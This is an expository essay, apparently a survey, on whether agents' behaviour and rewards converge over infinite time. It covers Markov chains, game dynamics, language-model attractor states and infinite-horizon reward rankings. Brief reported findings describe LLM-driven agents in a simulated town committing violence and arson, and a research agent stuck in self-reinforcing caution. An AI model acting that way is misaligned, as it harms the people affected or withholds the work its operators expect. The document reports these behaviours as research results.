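- Removing an initial part of the history makes no difference.
- Nor does changing how long a cell holds each value before switching.

The last condition matters because a simulation often pauses one computation to work on another. A cell that alternates 1, 0, 1, 0, … in the original machine might show 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, … in the simulation, and both histories need to have the same limit value.

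At stage ω, these conditions leave open only whether a cell that alternates forever becomes 1 or 0, which is Thomson's question about the lamp. A cell that settles must keep its value. Every other history is an endless alternation once we ignore pauses, and all endless alternations are alike once we ignore where they start. At later limit stages, the four conditions allow other rules, such as one that lets a machine escape from a loop after some very large infinite number of repetitions. Bournez and colleagues add a fifth condition to exclude these rules, and prove that with two symbols only the upper-limit and lower-limit rules satisfy all five.

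A rule based on averages, such as one that gives each cell the value it has shown most of the time, would fail this test. The history 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, … would give 1, and 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, … would give 0, although they differ only in how long the cell pauses at each value. In a simulation, the rule should ignore those lengths because they are accidents of timing. But a designer who wants to know how much of the time an agent spends in a rewarding state needs a rule that counts them.

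## Whether an agent's behaviour settles

The long-run fraction of time an agent spends in a state is well defined only if that fraction converges as the run goes on. It can converge even if the agent never settles in one state. When chance plays a part, the probability that the agent is in a given state at step n also matters. The state, its probability and the fraction of time spent in it can each converge without the others converging.

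An agent that flips a fair coin at every step to choose between On and Off never settles into one state, but its probability of being in On is 1/2 at every step, and with probability 1 the fraction of time it spends in On approaches 1/2. For the toggling agent, only the time fraction converges. If it starts in On, its probability of being in On alternates forever between 1 at odd steps and 0 at even steps.

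### Why a finite system ends in a cycle

Suppose an agent and its environment form a system with N possible states, and each state fully determines the next. By the pigeonhole principle, the system must occupy some state at least twice during the first N + 1 steps. Whatever followed the first visit to that state must also follow the second, so the system repeats the stretch between the two visits forever.

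The time fractions therefore converge. If the cycle is p steps long and c of those steps are in a particular state, the fraction of time in that state is exactly c/p over any number of complete cycles. Only the steps before the cycle began and those in the latest, unfinished cycle can move the fraction away from c/p, and there are fewer than N of them. So after n steps the fraction is within N/n of c/p.

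The state here has to cover everything that affects what happens next, including the agent's memory. An agent with ten bits of memory in an environment with five states makes a system with 2¹⁰ × 5 = 5,120 states, so it must revisit one of them within 5,121 steps. With a thousand bits of memory, the system has more than 10³⁰⁰ states. The proof still holds, but the guarantee N/n is useless for any run anyone could observe.

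### What a little randomness does

A Markov chain is a system that moves between states at random, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. The toggling agent is a Markov chain in which each probability is 0 or 1. It is periodic, with period 2, because it can return to On only after an even number of steps.

Now suppose the switch sticks with a small probability ε, so that the agent sometimes stays where it is. If pₙ is the probability of On after n steps, then

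pₙ₊₁ = εpₙ + (1 − ε)(1 − pₙ)

Subtracting 1/2 from both sides gives

pₙ₊₁ − 1/2 = −(1 − 2ε)(pₙ − 1/2)

At every step the gap between the probability and 1/2 changes sign and shrinks by the factor 1 − 2ε. If ε = 0.01 and the lamp starts in On, the gap falls from 0.5 to about 0.07 after 100 steps and 0.00002 after 500. The lamp still switches 99 times out of 100. But each time the switch sticks, the alternation is delayed by one step, and after enough delays the starting state no longer helps predict whether the lamp is on.

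The same holds for any finite Markov chain. Li (2021), in *Fundamental Limits of Reinforcement Learning in Environment with Endogeneous and Exogeneous Uncertainty*, notes that under a stationary policy the running average always has a limit, while the ordinary limit exists if the chain is aperiodic, meaning that its possible return times have no common factor above 1. Li also removes periodicity with a standard trick, giving the agent an artificial chance of staying put at each step. This leaves the long-run averages unchanged but allows a planning algorithm to converge.

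Different runs of the same chain may still have different limits. If a robot wanders at random until it falls down one of two stairwells, its position settles in every run, but not always in the same place.

### What can stop the fractions from settling

These results assume finitely many states and fixed rules. Without these assumptions, an agent could alternate between On and Off in blocks that keep doubling in length, like Hutter's sequence, and the fraction of time it spends in each would never settle. This requires counting higher and higher, which is impossible with finite memory.

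A policy that changes with time can do the same without memory. For example, it can be On whenever the step number has an odd number of binary digits. Step 1 has one digit, steps 2 and 3 have two, steps 4 to 7 have three, and so on, which gives the doubling blocks. We could make this a fixed rule by including the step number in the state, but the system would then have infinitely many states and never revisit one.

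The environment can also keep an agent's behaviour from settling. Suppose the agent copies a signal light, and somebody turns the light on and off, with each on or off period twice as long as the one before. The agent's policy is stationary and needs no memory, yet the fraction of time it has spent on each action never settles.

A changing environment does not always have this effect. Much depends on how fast it changes. Li studies problems such as managing a radio network, where channel quality and demand vary over time, and measures the total change V in the environment's rewards and transition probabilities over T steps. The proposed learning algorithm falls short of the best possible total reward by at most roughly V^(1/3) × T^(2/3), ignoring factors that depend on the size of the problem. The shortfall per step is therefore at most about (V/T)^(1/3), which shrinks towards zero if the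 changes become rarer or smaller over time. The formula does not guarantee this for an environment that keeps changing at a steady rate.

### Systems with historic behaviour

Time averages can fail to settle even under a fixed, deterministic law with no clock and no outside interference. Mathematicians call this historic behaviour. *On Takens' Last Problem* (2016) defines a run as having historic behaviour if the time average of some continuous function of the state does not converge, and remarks that such a run retains information about its past.

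Araujo and Pinheiro (2016), in *Abundance of wild historic behavior*, describe an example attributed to Rufus Bowen. A point moves in the plane inside an eye-shaped loop whose two corners, A and B, are places where motion stops. The point spirals outward towards the loop. It slows near each corner and, because it passes closer each time, stays there longer. The fraction of time spent near A has an upper limit of σ/(1 + σ) and a lower limit of 1/(1 + λ), where σ and λ depend on how strongly the flow draws points in and pushes them away at the corners. If both are 2, the limits are 2/3 and 1/3, as for Hutter's blocks.

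The pigeonhole argument does not apply because the point has infinitely many possible positions. Its distance from the loop plays the same role as the growing counter in the agent's memory. Averaging the averages does not help either. Araujo and Pinheiro cite a proof that if the time average of a bounded quantity does not converge, then no higher-order average of it converges.

Bowen's example looks contrived, and the mathematician Floris Takens asked whether there is a class of systems in which historic behaviour persists under small changes to the law and affects a set of starting points with positive area or volume. According to *Takens' Last Problem and strong pluripotency* (2024), Shin Kiriki and Teruhiko Soma answered this in two dimensions in 2017. They found that certain open families of systems contain a dense subset of systems in which whole regions of starting points have historic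 behaviour.

Nakano (2015), in *Historic Behaviour for Random Expanding Maps on the Circle*, reports a result by Araújo that suitable random noise rules out historic behaviour on any set of positive volume. Real agents are noisy and have finite memories, so they are unlikely to behave like Bowen's flow forever. They could still do so for a long time, and an observer who arrived during a long stay at A would probably conclude that the system had settled there.

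### Players who chase each other in circles

Two agents that learn from each other can keep changing their behaviour even though each follows a simple rule. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The matcher wins a point from the other player, the evader, if the choices agree, and loses a point if they differ. The game is zero-sum, because one player's gain is the other's loss. In its only equilibrium, both choose heads with probability 1/2.

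In fictitious play, each player always makes the best reply to the opponent's choices so far. Suppose both players start with heads and repeat their last move whenever the opponent's past choices are evenly split. The evader then plays heads once, tails 6 times, heads 14 times, tails 22 times and heads 30 times, and each later streak is eight rounds longer than the one before. The play never settles, but the evader's share of heads approaches 50%. It is 71% after 21 rounds, 62% after 73 and 58% after 157. Unlike Hutter's doubling blocks, these streaks grow by a fixed amount, so each makes up a smaller share of the history than the last.

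In 1951 the mathematician Julia Robinson proved that under fictitious play, the frequencies of the players' choices approach equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game.

Learning by gradual adjustment can give the same result, as in matching pennies. Let x and y be the probabilities with which the matcher and the evader choose heads. The matcher's expected payoff is 2y − 1 from heads and 1 − 2y from tails, so heads is better by 4y − 2. Suppose the logarithm of the matcher's odds, x/(1 − x), changes continuously at this rate, and the evader adjusts in the corresponding way. The product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) then stays constant, so the two probabilities circle the equilibrium without getting closer to it. The matcher's odds return to their starting value after each lap, so 4y − 2 averages zero over the lap and y averages exactly 1/2. By the same argument, x also averages 1/2.

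So it matters whether a designer takes the latest policy from such a process or the average over its whole history. The latest policy might be to choose heads every time, which any observant opponent can beat, while the average comes close to a policy that nobody can exploit.

### What a finite context window guarantees

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take into account. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, point out that this limit makes the model a finite Markov chain. The state is the text in the window. Each step appends a token and, once the window is full, drops the oldest one.

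If the model gives every token some chance of coming next, it can get from any full window to any other in K steps, where K is the window's length. Zekri and colleagues prove that the probabilities of the possible windows therefore converge to a single distribution that doesn't depend on the prompt. Left to write for long enough, the model forgets what anyone asked it. The text itself keeps changing. After n tokens, the probability of each window is within

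(1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/K⌋ − 1)

of its final value, where ε is the smallest probability of getting from one particular full window to another in K steps, and ⌊n/K⌋ is n/K rounded down.

One experiment used a toy model with two tokens and a window of three, which has 14 states. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks tokens. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities converged after about 300 steps. At 2 they converged after about 30, and at 0.2 they had not converged after a million.

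The guarantee is useless for a real model. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has more than 10⁹⁶⁰⁰ possible full windows. The probabilities of reaching these windows must add up to 1, so the smallest, ε, is less than 1 in 10⁹⁶⁰⁰. The bound stays close to 1 until the model has written more than 10⁹⁶⁰⁰ tokens. The paper's graph for larger models assumes that ε is one in a million, which is far too high for a model with so many windows. The model could settle much sooner than the bound guarantees, but only experiments can show whether it does.

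The theorem also assumes that only the model adds text to the window. Agents built on language models save notes, run programs and read web pages, so the text in the window is only part of the state.

### Language models that work on their own output

In one experiment, language models behaved much like the toggling agent. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked models to paraphrase a sentence, then to paraphrase the paraphrase, and so on for 15 rounds. They used 1,000 English sentences and eight models, and also tested Chinese sentences and longer passages. The models tended to alternate between two wordings rather than keep producing new ones. In one example, the US Senate filibuster was described as a "safeguard" in the seventh version, a "protection" in the eighth and a "safeguard" again in the ninth.

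To measure this, the researchers compared each version with the one two rounds earlier, scoring their similarity on a scale where 1 means identical. The average was 0.60 for Llama 3 70B, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. A text that had stopped changing would also score highly, but versions two rounds apart were more alike than consecutive ones, as they would be in a two-step cycle.

Wang and colleagues attribute the cycle to paraphrasing being reversible. The previous version is always an acceptable paraphrase of the current one, and the models assign increasingly high probability to a few wordings. Two further results fit this explanation. Other reversible tasks, such as translating back and forth, produced similar cycles, and the cycle grew to three steps when each new version had to differ from the previous two.

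The cycles persisted despite random changes of prompt and switching between four models. Editing 5% of the text after each round reduced the similarity score from 0.77 to 0.73 when the edits replaced words with synonyms, and to 0.62 when they swapped words around. But the main experiment always continued from the most probable of ten candidates, which limits randomness, and choosing a candidate at random weakened the cycles. Fifteen rounds also allow at most seven repetitions of a two-step cycle.

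Whether a text has settled can depend on how we describe its state. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) had a small model rewrite a sentence about music 50 times to make it more fluent, and measured how similar the versions were in meaning rather than wording. The meaning drifted for about 20 steps and then stayed in one region. By this measure, a text that alternates between two wordings with the same meaning has converged.

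When Tacheny instead asked the model to summarise the sentence and negate its main idea "in an abstract way", the meaning never settled. A second negation does not undo the first, because each summary discards details that the next step cannot recover. The study used only one starting sentence, and Tacheny makes no claim about the limit.

### Conversations that drift to the same place

Two copies of a model can also lead each other towards a common theme. In the May 2025 system card for its model Claude Opus 4, the AI company Anthropic described conversations between two instances of the model given complete freedom. In 90–100% of them, the instances soon discussed consciousness or their own existence. By the 30th turn, most had moved on to cosmic unity, with profuse gratitude, Sanskrit words, emoji and sometimes blank messages. The word "consciousness" appeared in all 200 conversations analysed,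 on average 96 times in each.

Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor, borrowing the mathematical term for a set of states that draws in nearby runs. The model also reached this state within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, even though it had a specific task or role in them. But when the two instances could end their conversation, they typically did so after about seven turns, before reaching the spiritual stage. The drift therefore depended partly on a set-up that kept them talking.

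Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, looked for similar effects in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. They converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its content and style. When a model debated a copy of itself, its final replies fell in a region characteristic of that model, and repeated runs ended in similar regions. When two different models debated, their final replies were on average 24% closer together than when each had debated itself. Ko and Geiping call these regions "attractor-like", and the caution is sensible because 20 turns can't show whether a debate would stay in the region it had reached.

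Agents working alone show model-specific habits too. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, told agents based on six models that they had no task and could do what they wanted. Each model had three runs of ten cycles, with notes carried over between cycles. In all six runs with OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3, the agents took up projects, such as designing an algorithm inspired by ants, and in all three with Claude Opus 4.1 they philosophised about their own nature. Grok 4 did something different in each run.

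### Runs that last for days

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), the longest and least tidy of these experiments, ran five simulated towns for 15 days, each with ten agents that could move around, trade, vote and commit crimes. The towns had the same rules and starting conditions but different models behind the agents.

| Model | Agents alive at the end | Course of events |
|---|---|---|
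| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | No crimes; 58 proposals, with 98% of votes in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Crimes accumulated at a nearly constant rate |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Violence and arson; all agents dead within four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Few crimes, no votes cast |
| Mixture of the four | 3 | Crimes rose quickly, then levelled off |

Akkil and colleagues, who work for the company that built the simulation, say that the towns converged to distinct attractor states. Convergence is certain only in the two towns where everyone died, because no agents were left to change anything. In the Gemini town, the total number of crimes kept growing while the rate seemed to settle, but 15 days is too short to show that the rate would have stayed constant. Crime levelled off in the mixed town, perhaps because agents grew more restrained, as the paper suggests, but deaths may also have left fewer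 agents to commit crimes. The published figures come from one run per town, though the researchers found the same broad pattern when they repeated the runs.

An agent's behaviour can also settle into a pattern its operators would not want. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that ran a long programme of machine-learning research. After its first bold experiment failed, it kept to cautious ones, and its caution reinforced itself. The paper concludes that the agent would not have escaped this phase without outside prompting, but because people did intervene, nobody knows how long the phase would have lasted.

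### When the best agent never settles

In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues object to treating learning as a search for a solution, after which the agent can stop. They argue that for some problems the best agents adapt forever. Their definition starts from a chosen set of basic behaviours, called a basis, and they regard an agent as switching between members of the basis as its history grows. An agent is a continual learner relative to that basis if it never settles permanently on one member. A problem counts as continual reinforcement learning if all the best available agents are continual learners.

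One example is an environment whose rules change with probability 0.001 at each step, without the agent being told. Each set of rules has a different best policy, so an agent that commits to one policy will do badly after the next change.

A simpler version shows how much reward an agent can lose by settling. Suppose an agent chooses left or right at each step and receives a reward of 1 if its choice matches a hidden setting, which flips with probability 0.001 per step. An agent that settles on left is right half the time in the long run. An agent that repeats its choice after a reward and changes it after a failure is right 99.9% of the time, because it is wrong only when the setting has just flipped.

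Like the toggling agent, this agent keeps changing its choices under a fixed rule. Relative to a basis of two behaviours, "always left" and "always right", it never stops adapting. But if we add its own rule to the basis, it matches a member of the basis from the first step and no longer counts as a continual learner. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that whether an agent counts as one depends on the basis. So the disagreement over whether an agent should settle is partly about what we count as its behaviour.

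An agent can also adapt forever while the fraction of time it spends on each action converges. The agent needs only one bit of memory, to store its next choice, and the hidden setting has two values, so together they form a Markov chain with four states. The agent never stops switching between left and right, and the fraction of time it spends on each approaches 1/2.

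## Adding up rewards that never end

An agent can follow one fixed rule forever and still have no well-defined total reward. Suppose the toggling agent earns 1 whenever it turns the lamp on and loses 1 whenever it turns it off. Its total reward would be the sum of 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, the series Thomson tried for the lamp. The running totals alternate between 1 and 0, so they have no limit.

Steady positive rewards cause a different problem, because the totals are all infinite and therefore tie. An agent that wastes its first million steps and then earns 1 at every step has the same infinite total as one that earns 1 from the start, so comparing totals ranks the two equally. If each step instead gives a reward of −1, all the totals are minus infinity, and the agents tie again.

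Economists met this problem when they compared policies affecting an endless series of generations. *Treating the Future Equally*, by Cai and Nitta, cites Tjalling Koopmans's 1960 remark that, for people who don't mind when satisfaction comes, "there is not enough room in the set of real numbers" to label all the levels of satisfaction they could distinguish. The same mathematics applies to a single agent if we replace generations with steps. *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* (Zame, 2007) calls an agent "perfectly patient" if it doesn't care what order its rewards arrive in.

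### The overtaking criterion

One repair is to compare the running totals as they grow, without ever forming an infinite total. Cai and Nitta (2008), in *Limit of the Solutions for the Finite Horizon Problems*, trace this approach to work published in 1965 by the economists von Weizsäcker and Atsumi. For two runs with rewards x₁, x₂, … and y₁, y₂, …, the lead of the first over the second after n steps is

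Dₙ = (x₁ + … + xₙ) − (y₁ + … + yₙ)

The first run is at least as good as the second if Dₙ is never negative from some step on. The first run is better if it is at least as good as the second and the second is not at least as good as the first.

An agent that earns 1 at every step is better than one that earns 1 at every other step, because its lead keeps growing. A lead that levels off is also enough. Suppose two agents earn nothing until they have learned a task and 1 per step afterwards. One needs 10 steps to learn it and the other needs 100. The faster learner's lead reaches 90 and stays there, so its run is better, even though both agents earn the same long-run average.

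Definitions of the criterion differ in close cases. Zame counts one run as better only if the lower limit of its lead is above zero. Compare a toggling agent that starts in On, with rewards 1, 0, 1, 0, …, and one that starts in Off, with rewards 0, 1, 0, 1, …. The first agent's lead is 1, 0, 1, 0, …. The agent is never behind, so it is better by the first definition, but the lower limit of its lead is 0, so it is not better by Zame's. Another such pair, from Lauwers (2009), *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, is a single reward of 1 and the rewards ½, ¼, ⅛, …. Both add up to 1, but the single reward is always slightly ahead, so the first definition makes it better. Lauwers regards this preference as a kind of impatience.

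Some pairs have no ranking under either definition. For example, one run has rewards +1, −1, +1, −1, …, and another has a reward of ½ at the first step and 0 afterwards. The first run's lead in total reward is ½, −½, ½, −½, …, so each run is behind infinitely often. The swings in the lead can also grow over time. If one agent's rewards follow Hutter's doubling blocks of ones and zeros, and a second agent receives 1 exactly when the first receives 0, then the first agent's lead at the ends of the blocks is 1, −1, 3, −5, 11, ….

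### Limits for sequences that have none

Another repair is to extend the idea of a limit so that every bounded sequence has one. The upper limit does this, but the upper limit of a sum can differ from the sum of the upper limits. The sequences 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, 1, … both have an upper limit of 1, but adding them term by term gives 1, 1, 1, …, whose upper limit is 1, not 2.

A Banach limit is a rule that avoids this. Semenov, Sukochev and colleagues (2019), in *Dilation invariant Banach limits*, define it as a rule B that gives every bounded sequence a number, respects addition and multiplication by constants, and meets three conditions:

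- A sequence with no negative terms gets a number that is not negative.
- The sequence 1, 1, 1, … gets the number 1.
- Putting a 0 in front of a sequence and shifting everything else along by one place doesn't change its number.

B therefore agrees with the ordinary limit whenever there is one, and otherwise lies between the lower and upper limits. Sofi (2019) explains in *Banach limits* that the usual proof that such rules exist extends the ordinary limit from convergent sequences to all bounded ones, using the Hahn–Banach theorem. The proof doesn't single out one extension.

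For the toggling sequence this freedom makes no difference, and the proof takes two lines:

B(1, 0, 1, 0, …) + B(0, 1, 0, 1, …) = B(1, 1, 1, 1, …) = 1

B(0, 1, 0, 1, …) = B(1, 0, 1, 0, …), because the first sequence is the second with a 0 in front.

If we apply a Banach limit to the running totals of +1 −1 +1 …, the total reward is ½, the number Thomson rejected as a state of the lamp.

Banach limits agree on some sequences and not on others. A formula due to Louis Sucheston, which Semenov and colleagues state, gives the range of values they take on any sequence. It uses the averages of the sequence over all windows of n consecutive steps. As n grows, the highest and lowest of these averages approach two numbers, and Banach limits take every value from the lower to the higher. In the toggling sequence, the average over any window of n steps is within 1/(2n) of ½, so both numbers are ½ and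 all Banach limits agree.

For the doubling blocks, the highest and lowest window averages are as far apart as possible. However long the window is, there are longer runs of ones and of zeros later in the sequence, so the highest average is always 1 and the lowest is always 0. Different Banach limits can therefore give this sequence any value from 0 to 1. If one designer used a Banach limit that scores the sequence at 0.9 and another used one that scores it at 0.1, they would disagree about whether it beats a steady reward of ½. Applying a Banach limit to the running averages instead of the rewards narrows the range to between 1/3 and 2/3, but the designers could still disagree because ½ is inside that range.

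Banach limits also can't define total reward in general. An agent that earns 1 at every step has unbounded running totals, so they have no Banach limit. A designer could apply a Banach limit to the rewards themselves, but this would measure a rate, which no finite number of steps can affect. An extra reward of 1 at one step adds the sequence 0, …, 0, 1, 0, 0, …, whose limit is 0, so the faster learner's 90 extra rewards wouldn't change the result.

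### Deciding which steps count

Shift invariance forced the answer ½, but a generalised limit without it can give the lamp a definite state. Semenov and colleagues point out that a rule that preserves multiplication as well as addition must assign either 0 or 1 to every sequence of zeros and ones. Squaring each term leaves such a sequence unchanged, so the number assigned to it must equal its own square, which is true only of 0 and 1.

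Ultrafilters provide rules of this kind. A free ultrafilter on the step numbers classifies every set of steps as either large or small. Exactly one of any set and its complement is large. The intersection of two large sets is large, any set that contains a large set is large, and no finite set is large. A sequence has the ultrafilter limit L if, for every positive tolerance, the set of steps at which the sequence is within that tolerance of L is large. Every bounded sequence has exactly one such limit.

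The ultrafilter limit of 1, 0, 1, 0, … is 1 if the set of odd steps counts as large and 0 if the set of even steps does. There are free ultrafilters of both kinds, and nothing about the sequence favours either, so the choice is arbitrary, like the choice between Aladdin's lamp and Bernard's. With the same ultrafilter, starting the agent one step later reverses the result. If a robot recharges at every tenth step, every Banach limit gives its recharging the value 1/10, whereas an ultrafilter limit gives 1 or 0, depending on which of the ten possible starting points it had.

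Choosing between the odd and even steps would settle only one sequence. An ultrafilter has to classify every set of steps, including those with no pattern, and nobody can write down a rule that does so. Lauwers calls a free ultrafilter a nonconstructive concept. Its existence follows from the axiom of choice, which permits infinitely many selections without a rule for making them.

Lauwers uses ultrafilters to rank every pair of runs, including those the overtaking criterion can't compare. An ultrafilter specifies which sets of steps count as large, and one run is at least as good as another if its running total is at least as high on a large set of steps. The rewards +1, −1, +1, … therefore beat a single reward of ½ if the set of odd steps is large, and lose to it if the set of even steps is large.

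Cai and Nitta use the same device to provide the room that Koopmans found lacking. They extend the real numbers to the hyperreals, which include infinite numbers of different sizes. A sequence of real numbers represents each hyperreal, and they compare two hyperreals by looking at the positions where one sequence exceeds the other. An agent that earns 1 at every step then has a larger infinite total than one that earns 1 at every other step. But the total of +1 −1 +1 … is 1 or 0, again depending on the ultrafilter.

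### Why no score can satisfy both conditions

The repairs so far have each given something up. In 2003 the economists Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved that some loss is unavoidable for any rule that gives each run a real number as its score. Zame and Lauwers both build on their result, which uses two conditions:

- Equal treatment of times: swapping the rewards at two steps leaves the score unchanged.
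- Sensitivity to improvements: raising the reward at any step, without lowering it at another, raises the score.

No score satisfies both, even if every reward is 0 or 1. List all the fractions between 0 and 1 in some order as q₁, q₂, q₃, …. For each real number r between 0 and 1, let run A(r) earn 1 at step n if qₙ is less than r, and 0 otherwise. Let B(r) be the same run, except that it also earns 1 at the first step where A(r) earns 0. By sensitivity, B(r) scores higher than A(r), so there is a gap between their scores.

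Now take a larger number s. Run A(s) earns 1 wherever A(r) does and at infinitely many other steps, because infinitely many fractions lie between r and s. If the extra 1 in B(r) isn't at one of those other steps, we can move it to one without changing the score. So A(s) has a higher score than B(r), and the gap for s lies entirely above the gap for r. This gives a separate gap for every real number between 0 and 1. Each gap would have to contain a different fraction, which is impossible because we can list the fractions but not the real numbers.

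Discounted sums violate equal treatment, and long-run averages violate sensitivity. The overtaking criterion satisfies both conditions, because swapping two rewards changes the running totals only temporarily, while an extra reward leaves a permanent lead. It can do this because it only compares runs and doesn't score them. Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero prove in *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams* (2007) that no numerical score can reproduce the criterion's rankings. A learning algorithm that needs one number for each run therefore can't use the criterion in full.

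### Complete rankings that nobody can write down

A designer might give up numbers and ask only for a complete ranking, in which, for any two runs, either one is better or they tie. In 1980 Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved that some complete rankings satisfy both equal treatment and sensitivity. His proof uses the axiom of choice to extend a partial ranking to all pairs. The economists Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel conjectured in 2003 that nobody could describe such a ranking explicitly.

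Zame confirmed this with a probability argument. Suppose fair coin flips set every reward in two runs to 0 or 1, and the probability that the first run is better is well defined. Reordering finitely many rewards doesn't affect which run is better, so by a standard theorem this probability is 0 or 1. Each run has the same chance of being better, so both chances are 0 and the runs almost certainly tie. Almost all runs must therefore tie with some particular run. But switching the first reward of every run between 0 and 1 makes each run better or worse, so the runs that tied with that particular run no longer do. The switched runs are just as random as the originals, so almost all of them should also tie with it, which is a contradiction.

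So under a complete ranking of this kind, the event that one random run is at least as good as another has no defined probability. Zame infers that we can't prove such a ranking exists from the standard axioms of set theory if we replace the axiom of choice with a weaker version that is enough for almost all of classical analysis. Even with the full axiom, we can't prove that any explicitly defined ranking meets the conditions.

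Lauwers reached a similar conclusion with what amounts to a pair of lamps. Given any infinite list of switching times, one lamp is on from the first time to the second, from the third to the fourth, and so on, and the other is on in the gaps between. A complete ranking determines whether the second lamp's run is better. Lauwers shows that deleting some of the times can always reverse the answer. In the simplest case, deleting the first time makes the lamps exchange roles, apart from a finite stretch at the start. Mathematicians call such an unstable classification of infinite lists a non-Ramsey set, and its existence also depends on more than the weaker axiom. Lauwers recalls that Hermann Weyl compared such existence proofs to announcing that there is a treasure without saying where it is.

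*Social welfare relations and irregular sets* (2020) strengthens both results by proving that these rankings require strictly more of the axiom of choice than Zame's or Lauwers's irregular sets do.

The results hold even if a ranking can ignore an increase in a single reward. If rewards can be any number from 0 to 1, Zame assumes only that raising all of them is an improvement. If they can only be 0 or 1, Lauwers assumes that raising infinitely many of them is an improvement. A designer who wants an explicit, complete ranking that treats times equally has to ignore even some improvements of this kind. The lower limit of the running average ignores some of them. If an agent earns an extra 1 at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, …, infinitely many rewards rise, but these steps become so rare that the increase in the running average shrinks to zero.

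Zame's paper also made the stronger claim that every such complete ranking leaves almost all pairs of runs tied. Greinecker and Nielsen (2026) refuted it in a correction to *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, giving a ranking under which almost no pairs tie. The mistake doesn't affect the results about explicit rankings.

### Whether an agent needs a complete ranking

An agent only needs to choose among the runs it can bring about, and a partial ranking of runs may be enough for that. Cai and Nitta call a plan optimal if no other available plan overtakes it, and apply this to a simple economy. In each period people divide their output between consumption and investment, and investing k yields an output of k^α in the next period, where α is between 0 and 1. Wellbeing is the logarithm of consumption, and later periods count as much as earlier ones. The optimal plan is to invest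 a fraction α of output in every period.

With α = 0.3, wellbeing under this plan settles at about −0.87 per period, so its total is minus infinity. If people invest half their output instead, wellbeing settles at about −0.99 and the total is also minus infinity. But the second plan falls about 0.12 further behind each period, so the overtaking criterion ranks it lower.

Chance can prevent the criterion from ranking individual runs. If two agents earn 0 or 1 by independent coin flips, the difference between their running totals is a random walk. With probability 1, it is positive infinitely often and negative infinitely often, so the criterion ranks neither run above the other. A designer choosing between policies can compare expected totals instead. These are equal at every step, so the two policies tie.

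Comparing expected totals can also settle a case on which the two definitions disagreed. Give the toggling agent the sticky switch described earlier, which fails with probability 0.01 at each step. The expected lead from starting in On is then

1 − 0.98 + 0.98² − 0.98³ + … = 1/1.98

or about 0.505. The running lead is always positive and converges to this value, so starting in On is better by both definitions.

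The criterion still leaves some pairs of options unranked, and an agent willing to take either option in such a pair can end up worse off. Suppose an agent is due a single payment of ½, and someone offers it the rewards +1, −1, +1, … instead. The criterion doesn't rank these two options, so the agent may accept. Before the rewards begin, someone offers to exchange them for a single payment of ¼. The criterion doesn't rank this pair either, so the agent may accept again, ending up with ¼ when it could have had ½. The agent can avoid this by refusing any option worse than one it has already given up, but then its choice depends on its past offers as well as the options still available.

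## Long-run average reward

Designers who want to score every policy with a single number often use its long-run average reward. For a stationary policy that starts in state s, Yu and Heidt (2026), in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, define this as

g(s) = lim (1/N) × (expected total reward over the first N steps), as N → ∞

and call it the policy's gain. The toggling agent's gain is ½ whether it starts in On or in Off. An agent that earns exactly ½ at every step has the same gain, so the objective treats all three as equally good.

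### A run whose average never settles

The definition fails if the running average has no limit. Hutter's sequence of doubling blocks is an example.

| Latest block | Steps so far | Total reward | Running average |
|---|---|---|---|
| one 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| two 0s | 3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| four 1s | 7 | 5 | 5/7 ≈ 0.714 |
| eight 0s | 15 | 5 | 1/3 |
| sixteen 1s | 31 | 21 | 21/31 ≈ 0.677 |
| thirty-two 0s | 63 | 21 | 1/3 |

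Each block of 1s is followed by a block of 0s twice as long, so at the end of any block of 0s, exactly a third of the steps so far have had reward 1.

At the end of a block of 1s, we can set the first step aside and pair each block of 0s with the block of 1s after it. If n steps have passed, two thirds of the other n − 1 steps have paid 1, and so has the first step. The running average is

(1 + 2(n − 1)/3) / n = 2/3 + 1/(3n)

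which approaches 2/3. Within a block the average only rises or only falls, so it never leaves the range between the values at the two ends. The lower limit is therefore 1/3 and the upper limit is 2/3.

An agent can get these rewards from a lamp that gives a reward of 1 at each step when it is on and 0 when it is off. The agent follows the time-dependent policy described earlier, which switches the lamp after steps 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on.

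*Infinite Horizon Average Cost MDPs*, a lecture from the Indian Institute of Science, has a similar example with payments of 2 and −2 and blocks of 1, 3, 9, 27, … steps. Each block is three times as long as the one before, so the share of time in the better state swings between values near 1/4 and 3/4, and the average payment between values near −1 and 1. *Beyond discounted returns* (Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille, 2023) gives an example with only one state. Its two actions pay 0 and 1, and the agent chooses between them so that their frequencies never converge.

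### Lower limits and upper limits

A designer can still score such a run by the lower or the upper limit of its running average, but the choice can change which of two agents ranks higher. The agent with the doubling blocks has a lower limit of 1/3 and an upper limit of 2/3, while for an agent that earns a steady 1/2, both limits are 1/2. The steady agent is therefore better when scored by the lower limit and worse when scored by the upper limit.

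Both scores are valid. For any margin, however small, the average eventually stays above the lower limit minus that margin. The upper limit only guarantees that the average will keep coming back close to it. If somebody else decides when to stop the agent and judges it by its average so far, the designer can rely on the lower limit. The upper limit suits a designer who can wait for a good moment to stop.

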